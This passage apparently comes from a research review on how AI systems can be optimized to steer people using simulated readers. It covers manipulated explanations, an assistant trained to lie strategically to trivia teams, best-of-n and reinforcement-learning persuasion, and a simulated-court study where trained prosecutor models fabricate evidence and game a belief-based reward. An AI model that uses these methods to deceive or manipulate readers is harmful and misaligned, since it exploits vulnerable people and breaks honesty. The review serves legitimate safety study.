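maximize P(the person decides t | x, m, e′), provided that the scores in e′ still add up to support m.

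The researchers started from random scores, calculated how a small change in each would alter the predicted probability of t, and adjusted all the scores accordingly. They repeated the calculation and adjustment up to 100 times. The method needs the weights of the behaviour model but no access to the system that made the recommendation.

Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether it was toxic. Each participant did one of these tasks and judged 15 cases. Li and Yin fitted the behaviour models to data from 272 people, then recruited 1,189 for the tests, in which participants saw LIME scores, SHAP scores or manipulated scores.

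They used each behaviour model for a harmful purpose and a benign one. In the harmful version, the target decision depended on group membership. In the income task, the target was "above $50,000" for every man and "below" for every woman, and in the reoffending task it was "will reoffend" for every black defendant and "will not" for every white one. In the benign version, the target was the output of a statistical method that combines a person's unaided judgement with the AI system's recommendation and is generally more accurate than either.

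| Task | People used to fit the model | Accuracy of the model | People in the tests | Harmful version | Benign version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 74% | 310 | Less fair (p < 0.05) | More accurate |
| Reoffending | 80 | 79% | 336 | Less fair (p < 0.05) | More accurate |
| Biased text | 72 | 65% | 259 | Less fair (p < 0.01) | More accurate |
| Toxic text | 42 | 76% | 284 | Marginal (p < 0.1) | No significant change |

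The accuracy gains in the first three tasks were statistically significant. In the toxicity task, people already made the right decision more than 80% of the time with ordinary explanations, so they had less room to improve.

Li and Yin conclude that manipulated explanations easily influence people, which is somewhat stronger than their fairness results support. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in false positives and the gap in false negatives, but in each task they report an effect on only one of these. A statistically significant difference can also be small. Still, steering people toward accurate decisions and toward unfair ones is more convincing evidence than either result alone. If the altered scores had merely confused people, their decisions would not have become more accurate when accuracy was the goal.

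Participants gave few signs of noticing the manipulation. On five-point scales, they rated the manipulated explanations about as useful, transparent and satisfying as the ordinary ones. The main exception was the toxicity task, where people who saw the harmful version trusted the AI system significantly less than people who saw LIME scores. But the survey asked only for ratings, which is a weaker test than asking people whether someone had tampered with the explanations. Each participant also saw only one type of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. Ordinary explanations can also match the system's predictions poorly. In the reoffending task, the correlation between the sum of the scores and the system's prediction was 0.97 for SHAP but 0.40 for LIME, almost the same as the 0.38 for the harmful version.

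Even the benign version is open to objection, because its scores no longer describe how the AI system reached its recommendation, and participants had good reason to think they did. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, misrepresenting information to someone causes process harm even when it leads to better decisions. A developer who used a simulator to choose the explanation that produced the most accurate decisions could therefore deceive users while trying to help them.

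### An assistant that chooses when to lie

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, compared two models of people as tools for the same attack. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. In each round, the students and the assistant all answered, and the students then discussed the answers and divided points among the four of them according to how much they trusted each answer. The team scored the points it had given to correct answers. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the other fifteen, it tried to lower the team's score without the students knowing.

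A wrong answer from the assistant loses the team points only if the students trust the assistant, and each one they catch makes them trust it less. The attacking program therefore used a model of the students' trust to plan when to lie. One version used a cognitive model, adapted from earlier research, in which trust depends on how many right and wrong answers people have seen. The other used a small neural network, trained on data from the game, that took account of the five most recent rounds. When either version lied, it gave the same wrong answer as the student who had been most accurate so far.

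The 13 teams that faced the neural-network version scored significantly less during the attack than before it (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the cognitive version also scored less, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The difference between the two versions was significant (p < 0.05). The neural network also predicted how students would divide their points better than the cognitive model, which was less accurate than simply assuming that everyone gets an equal share.

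The version that predicted more accurately was also the more effective attacker, as the best-of-n formula would suggest. But the evidence comes from only 25 teams, and the two versions differed in more than their accuracy. The cognitive version planned to the end of the game, whereas the neural-network version looked five rounds ahead, and they maximized slightly different scores. No team faced an assistant that lied at random or by a simple rule, so an unreliable assistant with no model of trust might have done some of the same damage.

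Under the neural-network attack, the students became suspicious and gave fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers, though Musaffar and colleagues judge that this came too late to prevent the harm. The researchers also replayed the recorded games to four language models and asked them to divide the points. The attack significantly lowered the scores of all four, so an attacker with no records of human players might be able to practise on language models instead.

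### Altered pictures and selected sentences

Image recognition is a harder test of transfer (how well inputs that work on a model also work on people) because the models used had learned to label photographs, not to predict people's choices. Someone with such a model's weights can calculate tiny changes to an image's pixels that make the model mistake a bear for a truck. People usually see these changes as meaningless noise, if they notice them at all. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that such changes could bias people who saw an image only briefly.

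In the experiments reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people could look at the images for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might be altered to make neural networks classify it as a cat, and the other to make them classify it as a truck. Participants then had to say which copy looked more like a cat. When the alterations changed each pixel by at most 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose the copy altered to match the category in the question on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A neural network that had not been used to design the alterations chose that copy on 85.3% of trials.

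Larger alterations had more effect. The average bias was 5 to 7 percentage points across four sizes of alteration, the largest of which was 16 levels. But the question about the omelette has no right answer, so participants had little else to go on. When the researchers asked people what an altered image showed, people made few mistakes even with the largest alterations.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared each image's effect on people with its effect on a network that hadn't been used to design it. The correlation was between 0.13 and 0.29 in three experiments. This is roughly the r in the best-of-n formula, though noise in people's answers probably lowers it. With correlations this low, a search using the network would find images that sway people a little, but would be poor at finding the ones that sway them most. When participants compared images from two networks, they more often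 preferred those from the network that relied more on shapes, as human vision does.

The researchers point out that a weak effect on each person can still be reliable across a population, and that a program can produce such images automatically. They also note that making a politician's photograph look slightly more like a cat is very different from making the politician look more trustworthy, which nobody tried in these experiments.

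A study of sentences found much stronger transfer, though it measured brain activity instead of choices. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned people's brains as they responded to 1,000 varied sentences. They used the scans to build a model, based on a GPT language model, of how strongly the brain's language network (a group of areas that process language) responds to a sentence. They then chose new sentences that it predicted would produce an especially strong or weak response. EL Gazette, a magazine for English-language teachers, reports that they chose 250 of each from a collection of 1.8 million. Tuckute and colleagues found that these sentences strongly raised or lowered activity in the language network of people who had not taken part before.

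Choosing the 250 sentences with the highest predictions from 1.8 million is close to best-of-n selection with a very large n. If the predictions followed a normal distribution, those 250 would average 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. The result shows that selection this extreme can still find sentences that work on new people, at least when the response is simple. It doesn't show control over what people think or do. Tuckute and colleagues found that the strength of the response depended mainly on how unexpected the words were and how well-formed the sentence was, and neither property makes a reader believe a sentence or act on it. EL Gazette therefore goes too far if it means thoughts or actions when it concludes that a model which can predict the brain's response to language can manipulate and control how the recipient responds.

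### From laboratory tasks to ordinary reading

These experiments suggest that transfer from a model to people depends heavily on what the model learned from. In the game with the squares, the adversary trained on a model of people playing that same game. It moved simulated players 26.4 percentage points above an even split and real players 20 points, about three-quarters as far. The smallest image alterations moved another neural network 35.3 points from chance and people only 2, about a seventeenth as far. Reader simulators could fall anywhere between these cases. A language model with a persona has learned from what people write, but not from records of how they respond to particular texts. A simulator fine-tuned on such records is more like the model of the game's players, so its predictions should transfer better.

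Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that real players were swayed less than simulated ones partly because the 484 people whose data trained the model came from a different group than the 157 in the test. A manipulator could fix that by training the model on data from the group being targeted. The researchers also warn of a problem that is harder to fix, in which an adversary pushes the simulated person into situations that never arose in the training data, where the predictions are poor. They kept their networks small to limit this, and suggest repeatedly testing the results on people and retraining the network on the responses. In their game the adversary had only four options on each trial, because each of the two squares either gave a reward or did not. Texts can vary in far more ways, so a search over them can stray much further from the simulator's training data.

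Other features of the laboratory tasks probably exaggerate how easily a model could steer readers. Participants have no reason to prefer the left square to the right one, a wrong choice costs them at most a cent, and they have to keep choosing until the experiment ends. The man with the gambling debts has strong feelings about borrowing, knows things about his finances that a simulator has no data on, and can close the message or ask his wife what she thinks.

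Other differences, though, could make steering harder to detect outside the experiments. The trivia teams found out that the assistant was unreliable because they learned the right answer after every round. Someone who takes bad financial advice may not discover it for months, and may never know whether other advice would have been better. The experiments also lasted minutes or at most a single session, so they didn't test whether steering builds up over months of conversation or whether its effects last.

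Musaffar and colleagues believe that the limitations of their attack make it largely ineffective in the real world. It requires feedback after each round on who was right, which is often unclear outside trivia games. A lender searching for persuasive messages would not have this problem, because he needs to know only whether the reader took the loan, which he could check in his own records.

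## Language models optimized against predicted readers

Someone with a reader simulator can use it to make a language model more persuasive in two ways. With best-of-n selection, they generate several replies and keep the one the simulator scores highest. With reinforcement learning, they use the simulator's scores to adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Selection doesn't change the language model, so it can only find replies that the model might have written anyway. Choosing the best of 12 makes any given reply at most 12 times as likely as before, so a lie that the model would produce once in a million replies stays very rare. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, although developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The trained model also works without the simulator, so cutting off access after training would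 have no effect on it.

Researchers have tested selection on large numbers of people, but they have tested reinforcement learning against simulated readers mostly on other simulated readers. The reinforcement learning results are therefore much weaker evidence of how the man with the gambling debts would respond.

### Selection tested on people

The main evidence on selection comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive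 conversation.

The researchers built a reader simulator from 56,283 conversations between participants and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Knowing how far each participant's opinion had moved, they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o as a reward model to predict that movement from the conversation so far. At each turn of new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw the one that the reward model predicted would move their opinion most.

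Selecting the replies predicted to be most persuasive added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9. This made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model, which moved people by 8.6 points without selection. The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this added only 0.26 points, an effect they could not distinguish from zero.

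For models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, selection added much less. It had no measurable effect in the experiment with 12 candidates and added 0.80 points in the one with 20, for a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less to choose between.

The best-of-n formula, gain = r × s × m(n), supports their explanation. If the whole conversation counts as a single choice among 12 candidates, m(n) is 1.63, so the Llama models' gain of 2.32 points means that r × s was about 1.4. With 20 candidates, m(n) is 1.87, so the companies' models' gain of 0.80 means that r × s was about 0.4. Either the reward model predicted the effects of the companies' models' replies less accurately (a lower r), or those replies differed less in their effects (a lower s). The second seems more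 likely, because the reward model was trained on conversations with GPT-4o and should have predicted the effects of similar models' replies at least as well as those of Llama's.

The program actually made a choice at every turn. If the gains from seven turns simply add up, each choice gained the Llama models a third of a point, and r × s was about 0.2 per reply. The experiment can't be used to determine r and s separately, but how much a better simulator could gain depends on their values. If r was 0.2 and s, the standard deviation of the replies' effects, was one point, a simulator with r = 0.9 would have gained about 10 points on the same assumptions. If r was already 0.8 and s was a quarter of a point, even a perfect simulator would have gained less than 3 points.

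Hackenburg and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound for another reason. They assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or citing evidence, and every candidate reply followed the assigned strategy. If the candidates had used different strategies, the reward model could have chosen from more varied replies.

Using information about each participant helped surprisingly little, adding 0.43 points on average and no more than one point with any method. The researchers gave the persuading model the person's initial opinion and reasons, fine-tuned models on such information, and gave the reward model the same kind of information along with facts such as age, education and party. But a two-hour interview could provide much more than a few demographic facts, and the participants were discussing public policy rather than their own debts. The average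 could also hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people.

### More claims and less truth

The researchers used GPT-4o to find 466,769 checkable factual claims in the conversations and another version of GPT-4o to rate their accuracy. They had first compared samples of both models' output with the work of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The most persuasive strategy was telling a model to focus on facts and evidence, which scored 2.29 points higher than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting an argument to fit the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own views before arguing, both techniques from political psychology, did worse than that simple instruction.

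The reward model seems to have favoured replies with more claims. Selecting replies with it added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models, but only 0.32 for the companies' models in the last experiment, where it also added less persuasion. If each claim adds 0.30 points, the 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that selection added. The 0.30 estimate comes from comparing strategies and may not apply to selection, but the number of claims probably explains only part of what the reward model had learned.

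Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. The table shows four changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, with their effects in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
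| Telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, instead of facts and evidence | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The last row suggests that false claims are a by-product of the search for persuasive replies and not what makes the replies persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers also found no sign that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. Selection itself reduced accuracy only slightly, but the losses were larger when several persuasive features were combined. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. These conversations contained 22.1 claims each, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. This works out to about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

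Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable. Akbulut and colleagues' definition requires someone to deliberately bypass or weaken a person's reasoning, and nobody designed the reward model to favor false claims. It scored replies only by how much they would change a belief. The participants still ended up with more false information, and a developer who checked the replies only for shaming or emotional pressure would have missed this.

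*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) gives more evidence about the role of claims, though it did not use a reward model. It compared language models with several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters. The models moved opinions 4.1 points further than debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its replies. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and its advantage disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%.

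Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. If an inaccurate claim persuades about as well as an accurate one, selecting for persuasion will not remove it.

### How long the effect lasts

Much of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained one month after participants talked to GPT-4o. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, or 14% of its original size. These figures come from conversations without a reward model. Using a reward model to search for replies might turn up ones whose effects last longer or fade faster than usual, because the model was trained to predict only the immediate change.

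Someone who wants a reader to act once may not need a lasting effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether an AI could raise money for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. People who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than people who had talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect any effect on a new donation decision. A temporary effect would be enough for a lender, because the borrower would still owe the money after changing his mind.

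### Training on people's recorded responses

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in three stages. They tested the resulting models on 835 Americans, who read texts on ten political issues. The first stage used conspiracy websites, mainly to stop the model refusing requests to be persuasive. The second taught the model to imitate arguments from a collection that Anthropic had published. The third used pairs of arguments for the same claim and made the model more likely to write the one that had changed readers' ratings more. This last method, preference optimization, trains the model directly on recorded responses, without a separate reader simulator.

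Training the model to imitate the arguments raised the average change in attitude by 73% compared with the conspiracy-trained model, a modest effect of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization added only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not significant. Dalmiere and colleagues note that both stages used the same collection, so the model may have had little left to learn, and that a nonsignificant result does not prove preference optimization had no effect.

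Their result for imitation seems to conflict with the 2025 experiments, where fine-tuning on persuasive conversations barely helped. The models' different starting points may explain this, since a model trained to write like a conspiracy website has more room to improve than one trained for ordinary conversation. There is also some reason to doubt their measurements. The researchers had not preregistered the study, and their personalized texts from GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did, whereas a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved Hackenburg and colleagues' participants by about seven points.

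### Reinforcement learning against simulated readers

For reinforcement learning, researchers usually have a second language model play the reader. They then have to decide what to reward.

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, reward changes in the attitude that the simulated reader reports. After each reply, the reader rates its agreement with a claim and with the opposite claim, each from 0 to 4. The researchers ask about both because language models sometimes agree with both. They combine the ratings into a score between 0 and 1:

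S = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8.

If a reply raises the score, its reward is

(S after − S before) / (1 − S before),

so the reward depends on how much room was left for improvement. Moving a reader from 0.25 to 0.5 earns a third of a point, while moving one from 0.75 to 1 earns a full point. If the score falls, the persuader loses the size of the fall divided by the earlier score.

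ToMAP also gives the persuader a forecast of the reader's thinking. The persuader lists three likely objections, and a small classifier predicts from the conversation how strongly the reader holds each one. Han and colleagues tested this with three simulated readers and three collections of debate topics. A persuader with 3 billion parameters moved agreement by 11.8 points on average before training, 14.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 17.5 when it also had the forecasts. GPT-4o moved agreement by 12.5 points. The forecasts did not help the smaller persuader until it had been trained with reinforcement learning.

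These averages include a case in which the gains from training did not transfer to another reader. The researchers trained the persuader against a reader based on Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its effect on that reader from 8.4 points to 14.7, but lowered its effect on a reader based on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 21.5 to 16.2. With the forecasts, the effect on the Phi-4 reader was 22.0, about the same as before training. A different persuader, based on Llama, improved against all three readers after the same training. Optimizing against one simulated reader can therefore make a model less persuasive to another, and a human reader could differ from the training reader much more than the Phi-4 reader does.

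Han and colleagues asked people to read 100 of the conversations and judge the simulated reader's final attitude. In 78% of cases, their judgements matched the attitude the simulated reader had reported. This shows that the reported attitude usually fits what the simulated reader wrote, but nobody tried to persuade the judges themselves.

Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, reward predicted behaviour instead. Their program asks for donations to Save the Children. At each turn it estimates the reader's personality as a list of 81 numbers and chooses one of 27 strategies, such as appealing to logic or praising the user. Its reward is

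0.4 × agreement to donate + 0.4 × amount donated − 0.2 × change of mind,

where the last term penalizes, for example, winning over someone who agrees to donate and then doesn't. A lender could use a similar penalty to avoid borrowers who would cancel their loans.

The program generally earned more reward when it used the personality estimates. But both the training and the evaluation relied on predicted rewards, and the predictions were poor. On real conversations, the predictors explained 15.5% of the variation in donations, 6.3% in changes of mind, and 1.5% in agreement, the last of which was not significantly above zero. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors may have affected what the program learned. Their results show that it got better at earning predicted rewards, but not whether it would lead people to donate more.

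Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, avoid a separate predictor by taking the reward from the simulated reader's own probabilities. In their method, PROBE-RPO, the simulated reader has a hidden psychological profile, such as a dislike of being pressured. After each of its replies, the researchers copy the conversation and put three yes-or-no questions to the copy. They ask whether the persuader has understood its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. For each question they record the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and the average of the three is the reader's belief, B. They then discard the copy, so the questions never affect the conversation. The reward for a turn is

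(B now − B one turn earlier) / 2.

A further reward at the end depends mainly on the outcome, from 3 points if the reader accepts the proposal to −3 if the reader rejects it. The method only needs the probabilities of the reader's possible answers, so a searcher that can get these from a language model would not need the model's weights.

In 120 test conversations, a persuader with 4 billion parameters won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the same model trained without the belief reward and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model that had only received instructions. On half of the test scenarios, the trained persuader also won over simulated readers it had not trained against, succeeding 75% of the time with one based on GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of the time with one based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

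But when Liu and colleagues doubled the weight of the belief reward, full acceptance fell to 30.0%, even though the reader's measured belief rose just as much. The persuader had learned to produce favourable answers to the three questions without getting the reader to agree. This is the problem of optimizing too hard against an imperfect simulator, and it appeared even though the same language model supplied both the measured beliefs and the final decision. With a human reader, the gap between measured belief and the final decision could be wider.

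The techniques these models learned were mostly not sinister, and good debt advisers and good salesmen use much the same ones. The PROBE-RPO persuader asked about the reader's concerns in about 80% of its opening messages, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for a commitment. After training, ToMAP's persuader conceded points and looked for common ground more often, and relied less on rhetoric and social pressure.

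### Fabricated evidence in a simulated court

Reinforcement learning had a worse effect in an experiment in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used records of trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A language model playing the prosecutor received a list of the evidence in the case. It had three rounds to persuade a second model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

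Before training, a prosecutor model with 4 billion parameters raised a stubborn juror's probability of guilt from 10% to about 59% on average, and one with 8 billion raised it to about 47%. After training, both raised it to about 96%. During training, the number of fabricated claims also rose from about one per trial to more than six, although the prosecutor's instructions required honesty. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, for example, the trained model cited surveillance video from a public house. The trained models also invented substantially more facts than before when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, which were roles outside their training.

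The strategies most strongly associated with success included misrepresenting evidence, making up facts and telling the juror what probability to adopt. Some honest strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with success, but the reward did not distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones. In the 2025 experiments on people, by contrast, instructing a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. One likely reason for the difference is that the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Real readers have no such assurance, though many still miss false claims.

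Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own invented claims beside the list of evidence and asked whether each claim was true. Claims invented later in training were easier to recognize as false, but the models became worse at recognizing them. The models made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked the question on its own.

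The researchers then compared several safeguards. Adding a list of 31 permitted and 11 forbidden strategies to the instructions reduced the smaller model's use of forbidden strategies by 6% before reinforcement learning began. Training the model first on honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, brought the reduction to 45%. Much of this benefit disappeared once the model started learning from the juror's responses. Sometimes the model wrote in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden, then used it in its argument anyway.

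Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues used a judge model to find forbidden strategies and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one. After 200 steps of training with the list and the penalty, the smaller model used 57% fewer forbidden strategies, or 72% fewer if it had also learned from the honest examples. For the larger model, the reductions were 55% and 60%. The penalty also reduced the gain in persuasion. The smaller model's effect on the juror grew by about 30%, compared with about 75% for the model trained without safeguards.

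After extra training to detect fabrication, the models could identify invented claims almost perfectly, but they used about as many forbidden strategies as before. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that recognizes false claims will stop making them when they earn a reward.

The penalty's effectiveness depends on the judge's accuracy. In a sample of 30 trials, human reviewers agreed with 95% of the judge's verdicts. Half of the models in that sample had trained with the penalty, so those models had not simply learned to fool the judge. The penalty still removed more coercion than falsehood. The judge's task was also easier than it would be outside the game, because the judge could compare every claim with a complete list of the evidence. It would not have such a list when checking, for example, what an assistant tells a man about his debts.

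## How accurate simulators are, and how much accuracy each use needs

A simulator that is too crude to certify a text as safe may still help someone manipulate a reader. To certify a text, a developer needs an accurate estimate of the chance of a harmful reaction for every kind of reader the certificate covers. A manipulator only needs to rank texts better than guesswork. Most published tests measure how well a simulator predicts survey answers, which are easy to collect and score, and don't measure either of these abilities.

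### One person's answers

Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) reports that early simulations based on interviews matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the same people matched their own answers two weeks later. The 85% is a ratio of those two accuracies, not the share of answers the simulations got right. In a newer version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues found that people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The last column below divides each score by that figure.

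| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| Interview and surveys, plus training on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% |

A guesser who knows nothing about the person already scores 75% on the relative scale. Demographic facts add almost nothing, while an interview and surveys together close about two-thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency. A simulator can also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Someone who would answer "yes" seven times in ten repeats his own answer only 58% of the time, but a simulator that always predicts "yes" is right 70% of the time.

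The extra information didn't help with choices that involved real money. In five economic games, the simulations that used interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The simulated players stayed too close to the choice that would earn them the most. A simulator with the same fault could underestimate the chance that the man with the gambling debts borrows £3,000 and bets it.

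Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it answer as that person's "digital twin" in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. They then compared the twins' answers with those of the real people. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the answer scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Personas with only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

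The twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they simulated. Peng and colleagues calculated this for each question separately, checking whether the people who gave high answers had twins who did too. Park's team had earlier reported a much higher correlation, but Peng and colleagues point out that it is a different measure, which compares each person's answers with their simulator's across questions. A simulator can do well on that measure just by knowing which statements almost everyone agrees with.

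The r in the best-of-n formula compares the effects of different texts on the same readers. Neither of these correlations does that, so it would be a mistake to put the twins' 0.20 into the formula. A simulator that predicted who bets every day but ignored the text would have a high correlation across people and none across texts. A lender could use it to choose recipients but not to word the message.

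Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the press release for Peng and colleagues' study in Science Advances, adds that the twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education and income. That would be a serious flaw in a certificate meant to cover people in debt. In Park and colleagues' combined simulations, however, the gaps by education and income were under 3 percentage points, no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, Science News, September 2026) reports that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they model. It almost certainly describes the same study as the press release, so it isn't separate evidence.

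Predicting a change of mind seems to be harder than predicting a current opinion. *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, describes a test based on interviews with 54 people. The best model inferred 77.6% of their current beliefs correctly but predicted only 68.6% of their answers in new scenarios. People's own consistency was 85.7%. On healthcare questions, GPT-4o was right about whether a person's opinion would change only 49.4% of the time, but when it recognised that there would be a change, it predicted the direction correctly 88.9% of the time.

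### Groups and experiments

Population simulators have an easier task, because they don't have to say which person gives which answer. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 language models on 20 collections of human responses, from moral dilemmas to opinion surveys. They scored each predicted distribution by its total variation distance from the real one, which is the share of responses that would have to move to a different answer to make the two match. The score is

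S = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction / distance of a uniform guess),

so a model that spreads its prediction evenly over all the answers scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Models did worse when they had to simulate specific demographic groups. Training them to follow instructions improved their predictions where most people agree, but made them worse where people are divided.

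Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones do well on surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports an average distance of about 0.06 on opinion surveys for Claude Opus 5.5, and about the same for a specialised simulator that runs on a laptop. Its questions differ from SimBench's, so the results don't show how much higher newer models would score on SimBench.

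A total variation distance of 0.06 is good for an opinion poll but not for a certificate that limits the harm rate to 2%. This distance is the largest error in the predicted probability of any set of answers. If that set were the harmful responses, the simulator could predict a harm rate of 0.5% when the true rate was 6.5%. Rare answers may be especially prone to such errors. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026, Pew Research Center) reports that simulated respondents make some answers look nearly universal and exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

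Experiments are a closer test of what a reader simulator has to do, because they measure how responses change when researchers change something. Across five published experiments, Park and colleagues' best simulations overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. But simulated and real effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92, so the simulations distinguished large effects from small ones. With only five experiments, the correlation is uncertain, but a simulator with this pattern would be far more useful for ranking texts than for certifying them.

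Chiron, a model fine-tuned on questionnaires, personal writing and the results of experiments, greatly reduces the exaggeration. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Chiron on experiments it had not trained on. It predicted the direction of an effect correctly 90.5% of the time and missed the size by 0.224 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for general-purpose models. An error of 0.224 is still about as large as what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. Chiron also predicted individuals' behaviour with an average accuracy of 0.504 across 29 kinds of task, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for general-purpose models. Its estimates of people's psychological traits correlated with their own reports at 0.390.

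In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 21.4 million interactions, and it came first or tied for first on 8 of 23 simulation tasks. In a test where simulators play the users of an AI agent, it scored 93.2 for how closely its reactions matched those of real users, who scored 93.5. Other measures in the study cover how well the model predicts the words people wrote and whether its messages have a human length and style. A simulator could do well on all of these measures without being able to predict which of two messages would lead someone to take out a loan. Zhou and colleagues also found that training simulators against a language-model judge taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so the realism scores also need checking against people.

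### Whether a text changes a reader's mind

The most direct evidence on accuracy across texts comes from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. They asked eight language models to play the poster and judge each reply separately, saying whether it changed their mind. Agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. Since half the replies had changed the poster's view, the best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time and the worst about 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

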